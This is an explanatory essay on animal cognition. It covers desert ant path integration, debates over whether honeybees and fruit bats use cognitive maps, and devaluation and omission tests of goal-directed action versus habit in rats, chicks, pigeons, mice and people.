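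The ant's vector depends on where the nest is, whereas nothing in the child's head depended on where the entrance was. He would have followed the same wall if the entrance had been on the other side of the building. If the ant walks another 10 m east, the vector changes by 10 m, and she uses the new vector to choose her direction. This meets Millikan's standard for a representation. The ant both makes and uses the vector, whereas one honeybee performs a dance and others use it.

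The vector can also be wrong. When the ant in the example searches 20 m east of her nest, she has measured the light and her steps correctly, but we would naturally say she is wrong about where the nest is. Lande could answer that her method has failed, as a sprinkler fails when somebody holds a match to it, and that a failure is not the same as a mistaken idea. But "mistaken" describes the ant more usefully than the sprinkler, because her error has the size and direction we would expect if she used the vector to locate the nest from her new position.

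Another argument for representation, from Gallistel and King, is that path integration needs a memory that the brain can write to and later read from, and that the networks neuroscientists usually propose cannot plausibly provide one. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, replies with a small network by Bernardet and colleagues. It has 36 columns of 100 memory cells, one column for every ten degrees of the compass. As the ant walks in some direction, cells in the column for that direction switch on at random and stay on, so the number of active cells shows roughly how far she has gone that way. Combining the columns gives the direction home to within about 20 degrees, which is similar to the error of real ants.

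Mole correctly points out that this network contains no explicit representation of the ant's location, but the totals in the columns determine her location relative to the nest, just as 30 m east and 40 m north did in the example. The network is better evidence that this information takes few resources to store than that it is missing. Webb goes further, saying that insects have a true geometric map "at least implicitly", because the nest, the feeders and the insect's own position all fit into one set of coordinates. But Webb also points out that the insect can reach its destination without working out where it is on that map.

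Ant researchers talk freely about what ants' brains represent, but this does not settle whether those brains represent anything. Dhein (2020), in *What Makes Neurophysiology Meaningful?*, found that researchers ascribe meaning to behaviour that reliably achieves something difficult. The Daily Ant's *How Ants Can Help Solve the Mystery of Intentionality* (2018) points out that Millikan's theory does not quite fit the way researchers talk. They may find this language useful whether or not the ants meet philosophers' conditions for representation.

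The vector is probably a representation, but only of how far away a place is and in which direction. The stored vector to a feeder also represents a goal in a simple way. Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, explain that the ant recalls an earlier state of her sum, which specifies the goal, and compares it with the present one. If an obstacle forces her off course, she can head straight for the feeder from wherever she ends up. Cruse and Wehner call their simulated ant "reactive", but they mean that it can use each memory only in the context in which it learned it. It still chooses its direction by comparing where it is with where it is going. The sprinkler cannot do this, and nobody has shown that the digger wasp does it when she repeats her inspection.

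The vector doesn't represent why the place is worth reaching. Spehr and colleagues kept ants in the sun for up to two hours with 10 m of their home vector left to run. Fourteen ants died in the longest trial. When the researchers released the survivors half a metre from their own nest, 76% ignored its plume, about the same share as among ants kept waiting for only ten minutes. The ants seem not to know that the point of going home is to get out of the heat. But entering the wrong nest would kill an ant too, so one that did know might make the same choice. A better test would make the nest useless to the ant without changing her vector, then check whether she still followed it.

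## Honeybees and the dispute over maps in insect brains

A honeybee that has found good food flies home and dances on the honeycomb. Other bees, called recruits, follow her movements in the dark, then fly out to look for a place where they may never have fed. A desert ant builds up a vector from her own steps, but recruits get theirs from another bee. Biologists have argued since the 1980s about what bees know of their surroundings. Some think a recruit has only a distance and a direction to fly. Others think she works out where the food is on a cognitive map of the land around her hive.

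### What the dance conveys

The dancing bee runs in a figure of eight and waggles her body along the straight stretch in the middle. The longer she waggles, the farther away the food is. The angle of the stretch gives its direction. The comb hangs vertically, and straight up on it stands for the direction of the sun. If the sun is due south and the food lies 60 degrees east of north, she runs the straight stretch 120 degrees to the left of straight up.

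Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, point out that the sun's compass direction can change by more than 40 degrees in an hour. Recruits allow for this because they have learned the sun's daily path. The dance is also imprecise. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues filmed 24 dancers for *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), and nearly all the dancers were off by more than 60 degrees on at least one or two runs. Recruits usually follow several runs and may average them.

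Suppose the food is 384 m from the hive, 60 degrees east of north. That is

384 × sin 60° ≈ 333 m east and 384 × cos 60° = 192 m north

A flying instruction only works from the hive. If an experimenter carries a recruit to a spot 600 m east and 100 m north of the hive, the same instruction takes her to

(600, 100) + (333, 192) = (933, 292)

which is 600 m east of the food. If she has a map and recognises where she is, she can subtract her own position from the position of the food:

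(333, 192) − (600, 100) = (−267, 92)

and fly 267 m west and 92 m north. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most researchers would ask at least this much of a cognitive map.

### Recruits released in the wrong place

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on farmland near a German village, with a feeder at the distance and direction in the example. They trained a few bees to visit it and let them dance. When a recruit left the hive after following a dance, the researchers caught her, fitted her with a small radar transponder, and released her at the hive or at one of five other sites. Radar recorded her position every three seconds. They tested 369 recruits, none of which had found food at that spot before.

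Wherever they started, recruits typically flew first in roughly the direction the dance indicated. Then they searched, and finally they flew straight home. The feeder had no scent, and only 3 of the 47 recruits released at the hive landed on it, so the researchers had to judge by the searches.

More than half the recruits from every release site made at least one strong run towards the real feeder, including 82% of those released at the hive. The researchers also released recruits that did not know the area because they came from a distant hive. None of these made such a run at one site, but 38% did at another, so a bee can make one without knowing where the feeder is.

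The results also depended heavily on the release site. At the two sites west of the feeder, only 17% and 28% of recruits came closer to the real feeder than to where the flying instruction led. At the three sites east of it, 45%, 69% and 94% did. Wang and colleagues explain that a recruit released in the west saw a landscape that fitted her journey, while one released in the east saw that she was flying away from the food. But the hive was also to the west, so a bee released in the east would tend to come closer to the real feeder even if she merely turned back towards home. Some flights are harder to explain this way. One recruit released in the east flew to where the instruction led, came back, and later flew due north over the real feeder.

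### Finding the food with vectors alone

Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant takes new shortcuts by comparing a stored vector with its running sum. Hadjitofi and colleagues tested whether bees can do the same with a vector from a dance. They trained bees to visit a feeder 12.4 m away in a tunnel whose patterned walls made the distance seem like several hundred metres. Then they caught trained foragers and new recruits leaving the hive and sent them through a different 2 m tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees to one side.

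A bee coming out of the 45-degree tunnel could turn back by 45 degrees and resume her original direction. To aim at the feeder's expected position, she would have to turn slightly further, because the detour has taken her 1.41 m sideways and left her 10.99 m to go forward:

45° + arctan(1.41 / 10.99) ≈ 52°

Both foragers and recruits turned as soon as they came out, and their average direction was toward the feeder's expected position. They left the camera's view in less than a second on average, which gave them little time to use landmarks. But individual bees' directions varied widely, and the group results could not distinguish a turn of 45 degrees from one of 52. Some foragers flew several different detours, and their paths seemed to converge on one place. This suggests they were aiming at a location, though the researchers say they need more examples.

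This ability does not explain what the displaced recruits did. They travelled to the release sites in a dark box, so their running sums did not include the journey and they needed another way to tell where they were.

Remembered home vectors might provide one. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee as foundation*, studied bumblebees with clipped wings in a plain round arena at Lund University. The bees walked from the hive entrance to food in the middle and back, with only polarised light from above for direction. After three days, the researchers turned the light by 90 degrees. At first the bees mostly left the food in the old direction relative to the light, which was now wrong, but they gradually switched to the correct one. The researchers then carried them to the food, so they had no running sum from an outward walk. The bees still headed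 mainly in the new direction, and less often searched where the old memory led. They had stored a second home vector without losing the first.

Patel and colleagues suggest that bees could store a home vector for each familiar place and combine these vectors to travel between places, an arrangement they call a "vector map". A recruit with such a memory might recognise the spot where the experimenter released her, recall the way home from there, and add the vector from the dance:

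(−600, −100) + (333, 192) = (−267, 92)

This is the same course she would get from a cognitive map, but nobody has shown that bees do this. Both of the bumblebees' stored vectors were for the same feeder, and the researchers did not test shortcuts. Webb's point that an insect's vectors implicitly form a map applies here too. That leaves a narrower dispute over whether the bee keeps her vectors together and can use any of them for any journey.

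### Shifting the clock

An earlier experiment tested whether bees find their way home by recalling vectors like these. A bee sets a vector's direction by the sun, using her internal clock to allow for the sun's movement. If her clock is several hours slow, she should fly in the wrong direction if she relies on a vector, but the clock should not matter if she relies on the layout of the ground.

Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, caught bees leaving a feeder at nine in the morning. They kept some under a general anaesthetic for six hours, which delays a bee's internal clock, and kept the others in a similar dark container. They then released the bees elsewhere in a large flat field. At first the untreated bees flew as if they were still going home from the feeder. The anaesthetised bees' direction differed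 by about 60 degrees, as the researchers expected. Then both groups turned towards the hive. Of the 24 anaesthetised bees, 19 got home, compared with 11 of the 13 untreated bees. After the first stage of the flight, the anaesthetised bees that returned took an average of 154 seconds to get home, and the untreated bees took 140.

With so few bees, the comparison can only rule out a large effect. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated how strongly the data favoured no effect over some effect. The ratio was 3.54 to 1 when they allowed for any effect up to a devastating one, but only 1.05 to 1, which is hardly evidence, when they allowed for a reduction of at most 20% in the bees' success.

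Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, objected that the experiment tested only one alternative to a map. Without using the sun or a map, an insect can remember what it saw when it was facing the hive, and later turn until the scene matches that memory as closely as possible. The critics rebuilt the skyline around the field on a computer. From two release points, the best match with the view from the feeder lay close to the direction of the hive. The original researchers had chosen a place where the skyline was almost too low for a bee to see, but the critics pointed out that a flying bee also sees the ground.

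They also suspected that the anaesthetic had erased the bees' home vector instead of shifting their internal clock. At least 8 of the 24 bees first flew towards the feeder where they had trained, which was also the direction expected if the clock had shifted. Fred Dyer, one of the thirteen, told Scientific American that the study was good evidence against the idea that bees add up vectors pegged to the sun, although he and the others questioned that evidence in their letter. He was not convinced that bees have a map.

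Remembered views are a less convincing explanation for the displaced recruits, because the recruits had never fed at the feeder and had no reason to store a view of it as a goal. They are therefore better evidence for a map than the bees with shifted clocks.

### Expecting a road

Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that recruits recall the landscape while following a dance. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, tested this with dancers that had flown north along a gravel road. The dance indicated the distance and direction but not the road. The researchers released recruits at the hive, on a similar road, or on open grass 185 m from that second road.

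All 21 recruits released at the hive began with a straight flight in the danced direction, as did 19 of 24 released on the second road and 12 of 21 released on the grass. The difference between the road and grass groups could easily be chance, but their searches differed more clearly. Those released on the second road searched in long stretches along it and another road nearby, whereas those released on the grass mostly stayed close to where they had started.

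Recruits from a distant hive did not follow this road, which is evidence against the idea that bees simply like to follow roads. Another comparison, with recruits whose dancers had flown over grass, is less helpful. These bees, released at the same point on the road, should not have expected a road, but their searches also stretched partly along it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the feeder, which stood beside the road in that experiment, so bees heading for the food would have looked much like bees following the road.

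Even if recruits expect a road, they may not need a map. A bee that had explored the area north of her hive could have associated the road with that direction, then recalled the road when a dance sent her north.

### Two ideas of good evidence

*The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) traces the dispute to the biologists Randolf Menzel, who took part in all the radar studies described above, and Rüdiger Wehner, who studied desert ants. Both were doctoral students of the bee researcher Martin Lindauer in Frankfurt. In 1990 they agreed in a joint paper that ants and bees have no cognitive map. Menzel began to change his mind around 2000, partly because radar showed what displaced bees did after they flew out of sight.

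The two men largely agree on what a map would be. In Wehner's account, an insect knows where to go but not where it is. He is wary of assuming that animals solve problems the way people would, and does not accept that they have a map if separate, simpler routines can produce the same behaviour. His group later extended Cruse and Wehner's model to also reproduce the results of the 2014 experiments.

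Menzel thinks biologists expect too little of small brains, and he counts bees' flexible new routes over natural distances as evidence for a map. He accepts that a model without a map can reproduce some of his results, but he does not accept that such a model is simpler for a brain to run. He also objects that the model's settings come from ants, which walk short distances and see the ground close up, while bees fly for kilometres and see it from above. He thinks only studies of the brain's cells can settle the question.

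Wehner's rule is a good safeguard when interpreting a single experiment. But researchers can keep adding routines to a model until it fits each new result, so the model must also make predictions that could prove wrong. The experiments with displaced recruit bees come close to the test that Cruse and Wehner proposed for carried ants. The recruits first set off towards the wrong place, as a model without a map would predict, and then many flew towards the right one. Wang's team argued in 2023 that existing models could not explain this.

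### Fruit bats

The case for maps is stronger in mammals, where brain recordings support it, but it has had critics there too. Dhein quotes Benhamou, who wrote in 1996 that the cognitive map was an assumption that "should be abandoned".

Some of the best evidence from wild mammals comes from Egyptian fruit bats in Israel. In *Science* in 2020, Sivan Toledo and colleagues reported tracking 172 bats over four years. The bats flew long, straight routes to particular fruit trees, often took shortcuts between them, and rarely searched at random. In the same issue, Lee Harten and colleagues reported following young bats from their first flights outdoors. Because the researchers knew where each bat had been, they could tell when a shortcut was new, which is difficult with wild animals.

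The objection about remembered views also applies to fruit bats. They see well at night and fly high enough to navigate by distant hills and buildings, so they could take a new straight route without a map. Toledo's team used simulations and analyses of the flight paths to argue against simpler explanations, but neither study could control what the bats saw as closely as is possible in a laboratory.

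In a 2024 study in *Current Biology*, Harten and colleagues kept bats in their colony for different lengths of time and then let them out. After a day inside, the bats went back to trees they had recently visited. After a week, experienced bats avoided trees whose fruit would have run out by then, but young bats did not. Bats also flew past other good trees on the way to their first tree of the night, and flew faster when it was farther away, as if they had chosen it before leaving.

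These bats seem to remember where a tree is, what it offers and for how long. But an experienced bat could have learned to avoid certain trees after a long absence without picturing them bare. A bat could also fly faster to a distant tree if it had a destination but no wider plan.

### What a map leaves out

A map shows where things are but not which of them are worth visiting. A bee could have an excellent map and still respond to every dance by flying to the place it indicates. Her route would be flexible, but her choice of destination would be a fixed response. She would represent the place as her goal without representing the sugar water she was going there to get.

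The two schools also disagree about how an insect's memories are connected to its motivation. In the model without a map, motivation determines which memories can guide the insect. On Menzel's view, the map holds the same information whatever the bee wants, so a bee looking for food and a bee going home could use the same memory of a stream for different purposes. Such a memory would be useful for planning, but having it does not show that the bee plans.

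Bees sometimes choose between destinations. *Navigation outside of the box* describes bees that knew one feeder from experience and had learned of another from a dance. Some took shortcuts between the two, and how readily they did so depended on how much effort the flight took. They may have weighed the food against the effort, but a simple tendency to try a second place if it was near enough would look similar. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* proposes that a bee remembers what a resource is and when it is available, as well as where it is and how to reach it. If so, she might be able to choose a place because of what she expects to find there.

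A devaluation test could check this. An experimenter could let bees learn inside the hive that a certain food now makes them ill, then have them follow a dance for a feeder where they had previously found that food. If they still flew straight there, their map would be guiding them to food they no longer wanted. If they stayed in the hive or went to a different feeder, while bees that had fallen ill after eating something else still flew out, this would be evidence that they used the map to get a particular outcome.

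## Chicks, pigeons and rats: tests of whether an action is done for its outcome

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have run devaluation tests on rats much like the one just proposed for bees. The tests grew out of an older argument about what rats learn when they learn a maze.

Many psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century thought that animals learn connections between stimuli and responses. In Clark Hull's version, a hungry rat turns right at a junction, finds food and becomes less hungry, and this strengthens the connection between the junction and the right turn. Eventually the junction alone triggers the turn. Hull advised his colleagues to think of an animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot", so they would not be tempted to credit it with purposes. His rival Edward Tolman thought rats learn how the things around them are related, come to expect food in a particular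 place, and choose their route accordingly.

### Tolman's mazes

*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how Tolman's laboratory tested the two theories against each other in a plus-shaped maze. The rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For one group, the food was always in the same arm, say the west, so they had to turn right when they came from the north and left when they came from the south. For another group, the food was moved between arms so that a right turn always led to it. The group that had to learn a place learned much faster than the group that had to learn a turn, which favoured Tolman's theory.

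Other laboratories did not always get this result. In a later version of the maze, a rat always starts from the north and finds food in the west, so it can succeed by learning either the place or the turn. The experimenter then starts it from the south. A rat that has learned the place now turns left, while one that has learned to turn right does so again and moves away from the food. What a rat learns depends on how much training it has had and what it can see from the maze. According to *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014), trained rats often go to the place, while rats with much more training may repeat the turn.

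Tolman also argued that rats learn without any reward, which psychologists call *latent learning*. In 1930, he and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with fourteen junctions once a day. Rats that always found food at the end made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. The next day, they made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had always found food. They had evidently learned the layout earlier and begun to use it once there was food at the end.

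These experiments are good evidence that rats learn more than a string of turns, but weaker evidence that a rat runs in order to get food. A rat could head for the west arm without representing the food there, just as a bee could use a map without representing the sugar water at her destination. Even in the latent learning experiment, finding food may simply have made the end of the maze attractive.

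### A belief and a desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter standard, which they defended five years later. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, hold that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on two things:

- a belief that the action causes access to the outcome;
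- a desire for that outcome.

The belief and the desire also have to combine rationally. A rat that meets the standard presses a lever because it wants a pellet and believes that pressing brings one. If it stops believing this, or stops wanting pellets, it should stop pressing. In the formula for expected value, the belief corresponds to P, the probability of the outcome given the action, and the desire corresponds to V, the outcome's value.

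*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) likewise defines a goal-directed action as one that adjusts both when its effects change and when their value changes.

### A food cup that runs away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) trained 40 chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup in a straight alley, then attached the cup to a device that tracked their movements. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so the chick had to walk away from the cup to reach it.

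Suppose one of these chicks starts 30 cm from the cup. If it walks 10 cm towards the cup, the cup moves 20 cm away, and the gap grows to 40 cm. If it walks 10 cm the other way, the cup follows by 20 cm, and the gap shrinks to 20 cm. For a starting distance *d* and a walk of *x* towards the cup,

new gap = d + 2x − x = d + x

so the chick can close the gap only by making *x* negative, which means walking away. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so the gap was d − x/2 and they merely had to walk twice the usual distance.

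Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. The chicks that had to walk towards the cup reached it on 99% of trials when only the cup moved and 94% when everything did. The chicks that had to walk away mostly chased the cup down the alley, and reached it on only 35% and 22% of trials respectively. When Hershberger switched off the device on the last day, all the groups reached the cup at least 96% of the time, so the chicks had not been too weak or too full to try.

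If a chick approached the cup because it believed that approaching brought food, it had a hundred trials in which to learn otherwise. Hershberger proposed that the chick tries to bring about a certain view of the cup and automatically corrects any difference between that view and what it sees. Walking forward normally reduces the difference, but in his alley it makes the difference bigger, so the chick keeps running. On this account, the chick has something like a goal, but it lacks a belief about how its steps affect the goal that it can revise when the steps stop working.

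In an *omission schedule*, responding cancels the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that food followed a small visual signal. It pecked at the signal, although it didn't need to peck to get the food. The experimenter then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the signal no longer predicted food and the pecking died out. But once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

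The pigeon seems to peck at whatever predicts food, regardless of what the pecking leads to. This is a *Pavlovian* response, like a dog going to its feeding place when it hears the bell.

### Giving the food away

An experimenter can also make an action irrelevant without making it harmful, a test known as *contingency degradation*. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance in any other second. The experimenter then starts giving it free pellets, with the same 5% chance, in the seconds when it does not press. The difference that pressing makes is

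P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press)

which was 0.05 and is now 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A press is still as likely as before to bring a pellet. If food simply strengthened whatever response came before it, the rat should therefore keep pressing. Moderately trained rats press less.

Free pellets also make a rat less hungry and draw it to the food tray, and either could reduce its pressing. Experimenters can control for both effects by training a rat to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then giving only one of the foods for free. Rats mainly reduce the action that used to earn that food.

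### Spoiling the food

Christopher Adams and Dickinson developed the best-known test of whether an animal acts because it wants the outcome. Bouton (2021) describes the usual design in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. Rats first learn to press a lever for pellets. Later, without any lever pressing, the experimenter gives them pellets and then injects them with lithium chloride. The injection makes them sick, and they develop an aversion to the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on different days and develops no aversion. Both groups then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. After moderate training, the rats with the aversion press less than the control group.

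If the lever still produced pellets during the test, a rat could press it, get a pellet it disliked, and learn from that to press less, even if it had never represented what the lever produced. Without pellets, it can't learn this way and has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that it no longer wants them. All rats press less when no food comes, so the comparison with the control group matters.

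A rat might also press less because the box now reminds it of feeling sick. If the experimenter spoils only the lever's food, and the rat stops pressing the lever but keeps pulling the chain, a general dislike of the box cannot be the reason.

Neither kind of test is enough without the other, because a response can be sensitive to one change and not to the other. Smith and Graybiel, and Balleine and Dezfouli, describe the usual pattern:

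| Kind of response | Does it adjust when it no longer produces the outcome? | Does it adjust when the outcome loses its value? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed action | Yes | Yes |
| Habit | No | No |
| Pavlovian response | Usually not | Often |

### Stored values and stored outcomes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards. Its researchers call the habitual system in the example of the hose and the bucket *model-free*, and the system that calculates from outcomes *model-based*.

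Suppose pressing a lever earns pellets worth 10 to a rat, and pulling a chain earns sugar water worth 6. Both actions always work. The model-free system stores

lever = 10, chain = 6

and has no record of which food comes from which action. The model-based system stores that the lever gives pellets and the chain gives sugar water, and separately that pellets are worth 10 and sugar water 6. Both systems choose the lever.

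Now the experimenter spoils the pellets. The model-free system still has 10 for the lever and 6 for the chain, so it presses the lever. The model-based system changes the value of pellets to 0 and calculates

lever = 1 × 0 = 0, chain = 1 × 6 = 6

so it pulls the chain, even though pressing the lever has never had a bad result.

The model-free system can catch up if the lever keeps producing spoiled pellets. A common learning rule moves the stored value part of the way towards each new reward:

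new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

With a reward of 0, the lever's value falls from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. After three presses it is below 6, so the system switches to the chain. If the test included food, an observer could therefore soon mistake one system for the other.

People seem to use both methods. In one laboratory task, a person makes a first choice that usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another, then makes a second choice that may bring a reward. Suppose the first choice leads to the less likely situation and the person gets a reward. A model-free system would repeat the first choice because a reward followed it. A model-based system would switch to the other first choice, which leads to that situation more often. People's choices show a mixture of these two patterns. Balleine and Dezfouli caution that it is hard to know what people have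 learned in such a complicated task, and that nobody knows whether the brain has a separate mechanism for selecting which system controls behavior.

Balleine and Dezfouli also doubt that habits and goals simply compete. In one experiment, rats learned two actions in alternation, always earning one food with the first action and then another food with the second. The researchers stopped rewarding both actions until the rats gave them up, then gave the rats some of the first food for free. The rats went back to the second action, because the first food had always come just before it in training. If the food had reminded them how to get more of it, they should have gone back to the first action. Making the rats dislike this food did not weaken the effect. But in related experiments, when the researchers devalued the food that the action itself earned, the rats performed the action less vigorously.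 Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that a cue can bring an action to mind much as it triggers a habit, and that the value of the action's own outcome then affects whether the animal carries it out. A single lever press may therefore be partly reactive and partly goal-directed.

### How an action becomes a habit

A rat that has pressed a lever for long enough may keep pressing for pellets it would refuse to eat. Smith and Graybiel describe this persistence as a defining feature of habit.

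How soon a habit forms depends on the reward schedule as well as the amount of training. Habits form sooner on an *interval schedule*, which makes a pellet available after some period of time, than on a *ratio schedule*, which requires a number of presses. If a pellet becomes available every 30 seconds on average, a rat gets about two a minute whether it presses 30 or 60 times. If each pellet requires 15 presses, going from 30 to 60 presses a minute raises the rat's pellets from two to four. One theory is that habits form when the rat's rate of pressing makes little difference to how much food it gets.

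Bouton's laboratory found that habit formation also depends on how predictable the rewards are. Rats that are free to press throughout a long session can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton and his colleagues trained other rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and only about half of the tones brought any food. After about 1,054 rewards, these rats still pressed less for spoiled pellets, which showed that they had not formed a habit. When every tone brought at least one pellet, rats did form a habit, although they earned the same total number of rewards as rats fed on half the tones.

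Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can fully predict the reward. This fits the experiments with tones, but when the cue was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether food came every time or only half the time. He thinks the lever may be a more noticeable cue, but does not claim to understand the difference fully.

Bouton also reports that habits are not permanent. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make an animal sensitive to the outcome again, which suggests that the habit had suppressed the animal's knowledge of the outcome without erasing it.

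Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for this in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They held the mice's heads still, which would let researchers follow the same brain cells under a microscope for days. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After initial training, one group had two days on an interval schedule and another had seven. Before one test, the researchers let each mouse drink its fill of the flavour it had worked for, and before another they gave it the other flavour. Both tests lasted ten minutes, with no reward.

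The mice with two days of training pressed less when they had just drunk their fill of the flavour they had worked for. The mice with seven days pressed about equally in both tests. The researchers then gave the drink automatically every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the wait. A mouse that never pressed could get about 180 drinks in the hour, and a mouse that pressed every ten seconds would get none. The mice with less training soon pressed less, while the others kept pressing and got fewer drinks. The mice with seven days of training were still pressing at a high rate the next day, in a test with no drinks.

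In another experiment, Manusky and colleagues used a virus and a drug to quiet cells in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habits. With this region quiet, mice that had trained for seven days behaved on both tests much like mice that had trained for two. They must still have known what the lever produced, since nobody had retrained them. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that habits are fast, so an animal may complete the habitual response before it has used what it knows about the outcome. Quieting the habit could have given the mice more time to use that knowledge, so the result does not show that the habit had been actively suppressing it.

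### Failing the test for other reasons

An animal that keeps working for a spoiled reward may have formed a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that it may instead be confused, have forgotten what the action produces, or have trouble combining what it knows with what it wants. In these last three cases, the animal could still be trying to reach a goal.

The experimenter may also have failed to make the outcome unwanted. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who trains hungry rats to work for sugar water, then makes them thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want it. If the rats respond as before, the researcher may conclude that they are not acting for the sugar water. This would be a mistake. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that rats adjust their behaviour when they go from hungry to thirsty only if they have previously consumed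 sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. They have to learn from experience what each is worth to them in that state, which psychologists call *incentive learning*.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in people. An earlier study had reported that people who spent three days practising pressing keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who practised for one day cut back. Three later studies did not find this effect of training. Two of them reported that most participants in both groups had kept pressing, and suggested that one day was enough to form a habit.

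Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snacks, since they didn't have to eat what they earned and could save it for later. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that stood for money, then told 107 students that collecting gold would now cost them money. About two thirds clearly adjusted, and even most of the others pressed somewhat less for gold than for diamonds. Three days of practice did not make people more habitual than one day did. Of the 52 students with three days of practice, 40 clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 with one.

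The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the gold as less unpleasant, and some may have misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed data from the two snack studies, they found that people who had gone off the snack less also tended to change their behaviour less. The correlations were modest, at 0.32 for the students and 0.20 and 0.28 for the earlier studies, so poor devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. People may also have formed habits but overridden them, since they had plenty of time to think. Other experiments have found that practice produces more habitual errors when people have to respond quickly.

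Weak devaluation is a less likely explanation for the mice, because the same procedure worked on the mice with two days of training, and a separate group preferred the other flavour after drinking their fill of one. The mice with seven days of training also failed the omission test, which does not depend on making the drink unwanted.

### Are the criteria too strict?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's criteria in 1995, arguing that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for spoiled pellets, we can always maintain that it acts on beliefs and desires by supposing that it has some other belief or desire.

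Heyes and Dickinson agreed that no single test is decisive, and had given the thirsty rats as an example of how a test can mislead. But they were more worried about people seeing purpose where there is none. People readily do this, even with a sunflower turning towards the sun, so anyone who credits an animal with beliefs and desires should be able to say what evidence would count against that claim.

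Allen and Bekoff also suggested that Hershberger's chicks may have kept chasing the cup because they reached it on about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied that if occasional success had sustained the pigeon's belief about pecking, the pecking should not have returned after a run of trials in which *not* pecking brought food. This is a strong reply for the pigeon, but it does not show that the chicks also stopped their behavior and then resumed it.

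Another objection was that the tests take too little account of how animals evolved and live in nature. Chicks in the wild, for example, never meet a food cup that moves away from them. Heyes and Dickinson replied that evolution makes even mindless behaviour look rational under natural conditions, so an experimenter has to create conditions in which the usual response no longer works. The digger wasp's careful sealing of her burrow looks sensible, but she seals it even after somebody has emptied it. Still, failure in an unnatural test is weaker evidence than success, because an animal that has goals in everyday life may be unable to learn what the test requires.

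Allen and Bekoff thought that an action might fail the tests and still come from a mental state, such as a bee's cognitive map. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell, since a map can affect a bee's behaviour without the bee having any beliefs about the land. They wanted to see behaviour that was rational given what the map represents.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, argues that scientists should compare many animals and machines before settling on a definition of such mental states. Chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew its atomic structure, and a strict definition based on those properties could have misled them. He also recommends looking at more than one action. A man who takes an umbrella, warns his friends about the weather and puts his houseplants out in the yard gives much better evidence that he expects rain than a man who only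 takes the umbrella. Similarly, a rat that adjusts to spoiled food, free food and omission gives better evidence that it acts for an outcome than a rat that has passed only one of these tests.

### Why the rat wants the pellet

A rat that passes these tests has a representation of its goal that guides its choice. This representation is richer than an ant's stored vector to a feeder, because it includes what the rat will get as well as how to get it. But the tests don't show whether the rat knows why the outcome is worth having.

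Incentive learning suggests that a rat may not understand that food pellets are good because they relieve hunger. If it did, it might infer that pellets would be less useful the first time it was thirsty but not hungry. Dickinson and Dawson's rats had to try the food in that state before they treated it as less valuable. They may have lacked some information needed for the inference, but their behaviour is what we would expect if a rat just remembers how good a food was when it last ate it in that condition.

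Taste aversion is no better evidence that the rat grasps a reason. The injection, not the pellets, caused the sickness, so the rat gives up harmless food and could not explain its choice correctly. People may also be repelled by a dish they ate just before falling ill, even when they know that a virus caused the illness.

An experimenter could also test whether an animal wants an outcome for a further reason. Suppose a rat presses a lever for tokens and exchanges them for food at a machine. The experimenter lets it discover, with no tokens around, that the machine is empty. If the rat then presses less for tokens at its very next chance, it probably wanted them for the food, though it might still have no idea why it wants food. It would have dropped a goal because the reason for pursuing it had gone, much as the farmer's daughter stopped carrying water once the horses were safe.

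## Pigeon-guided missiles and homing torpedoes: whose purpose is it?

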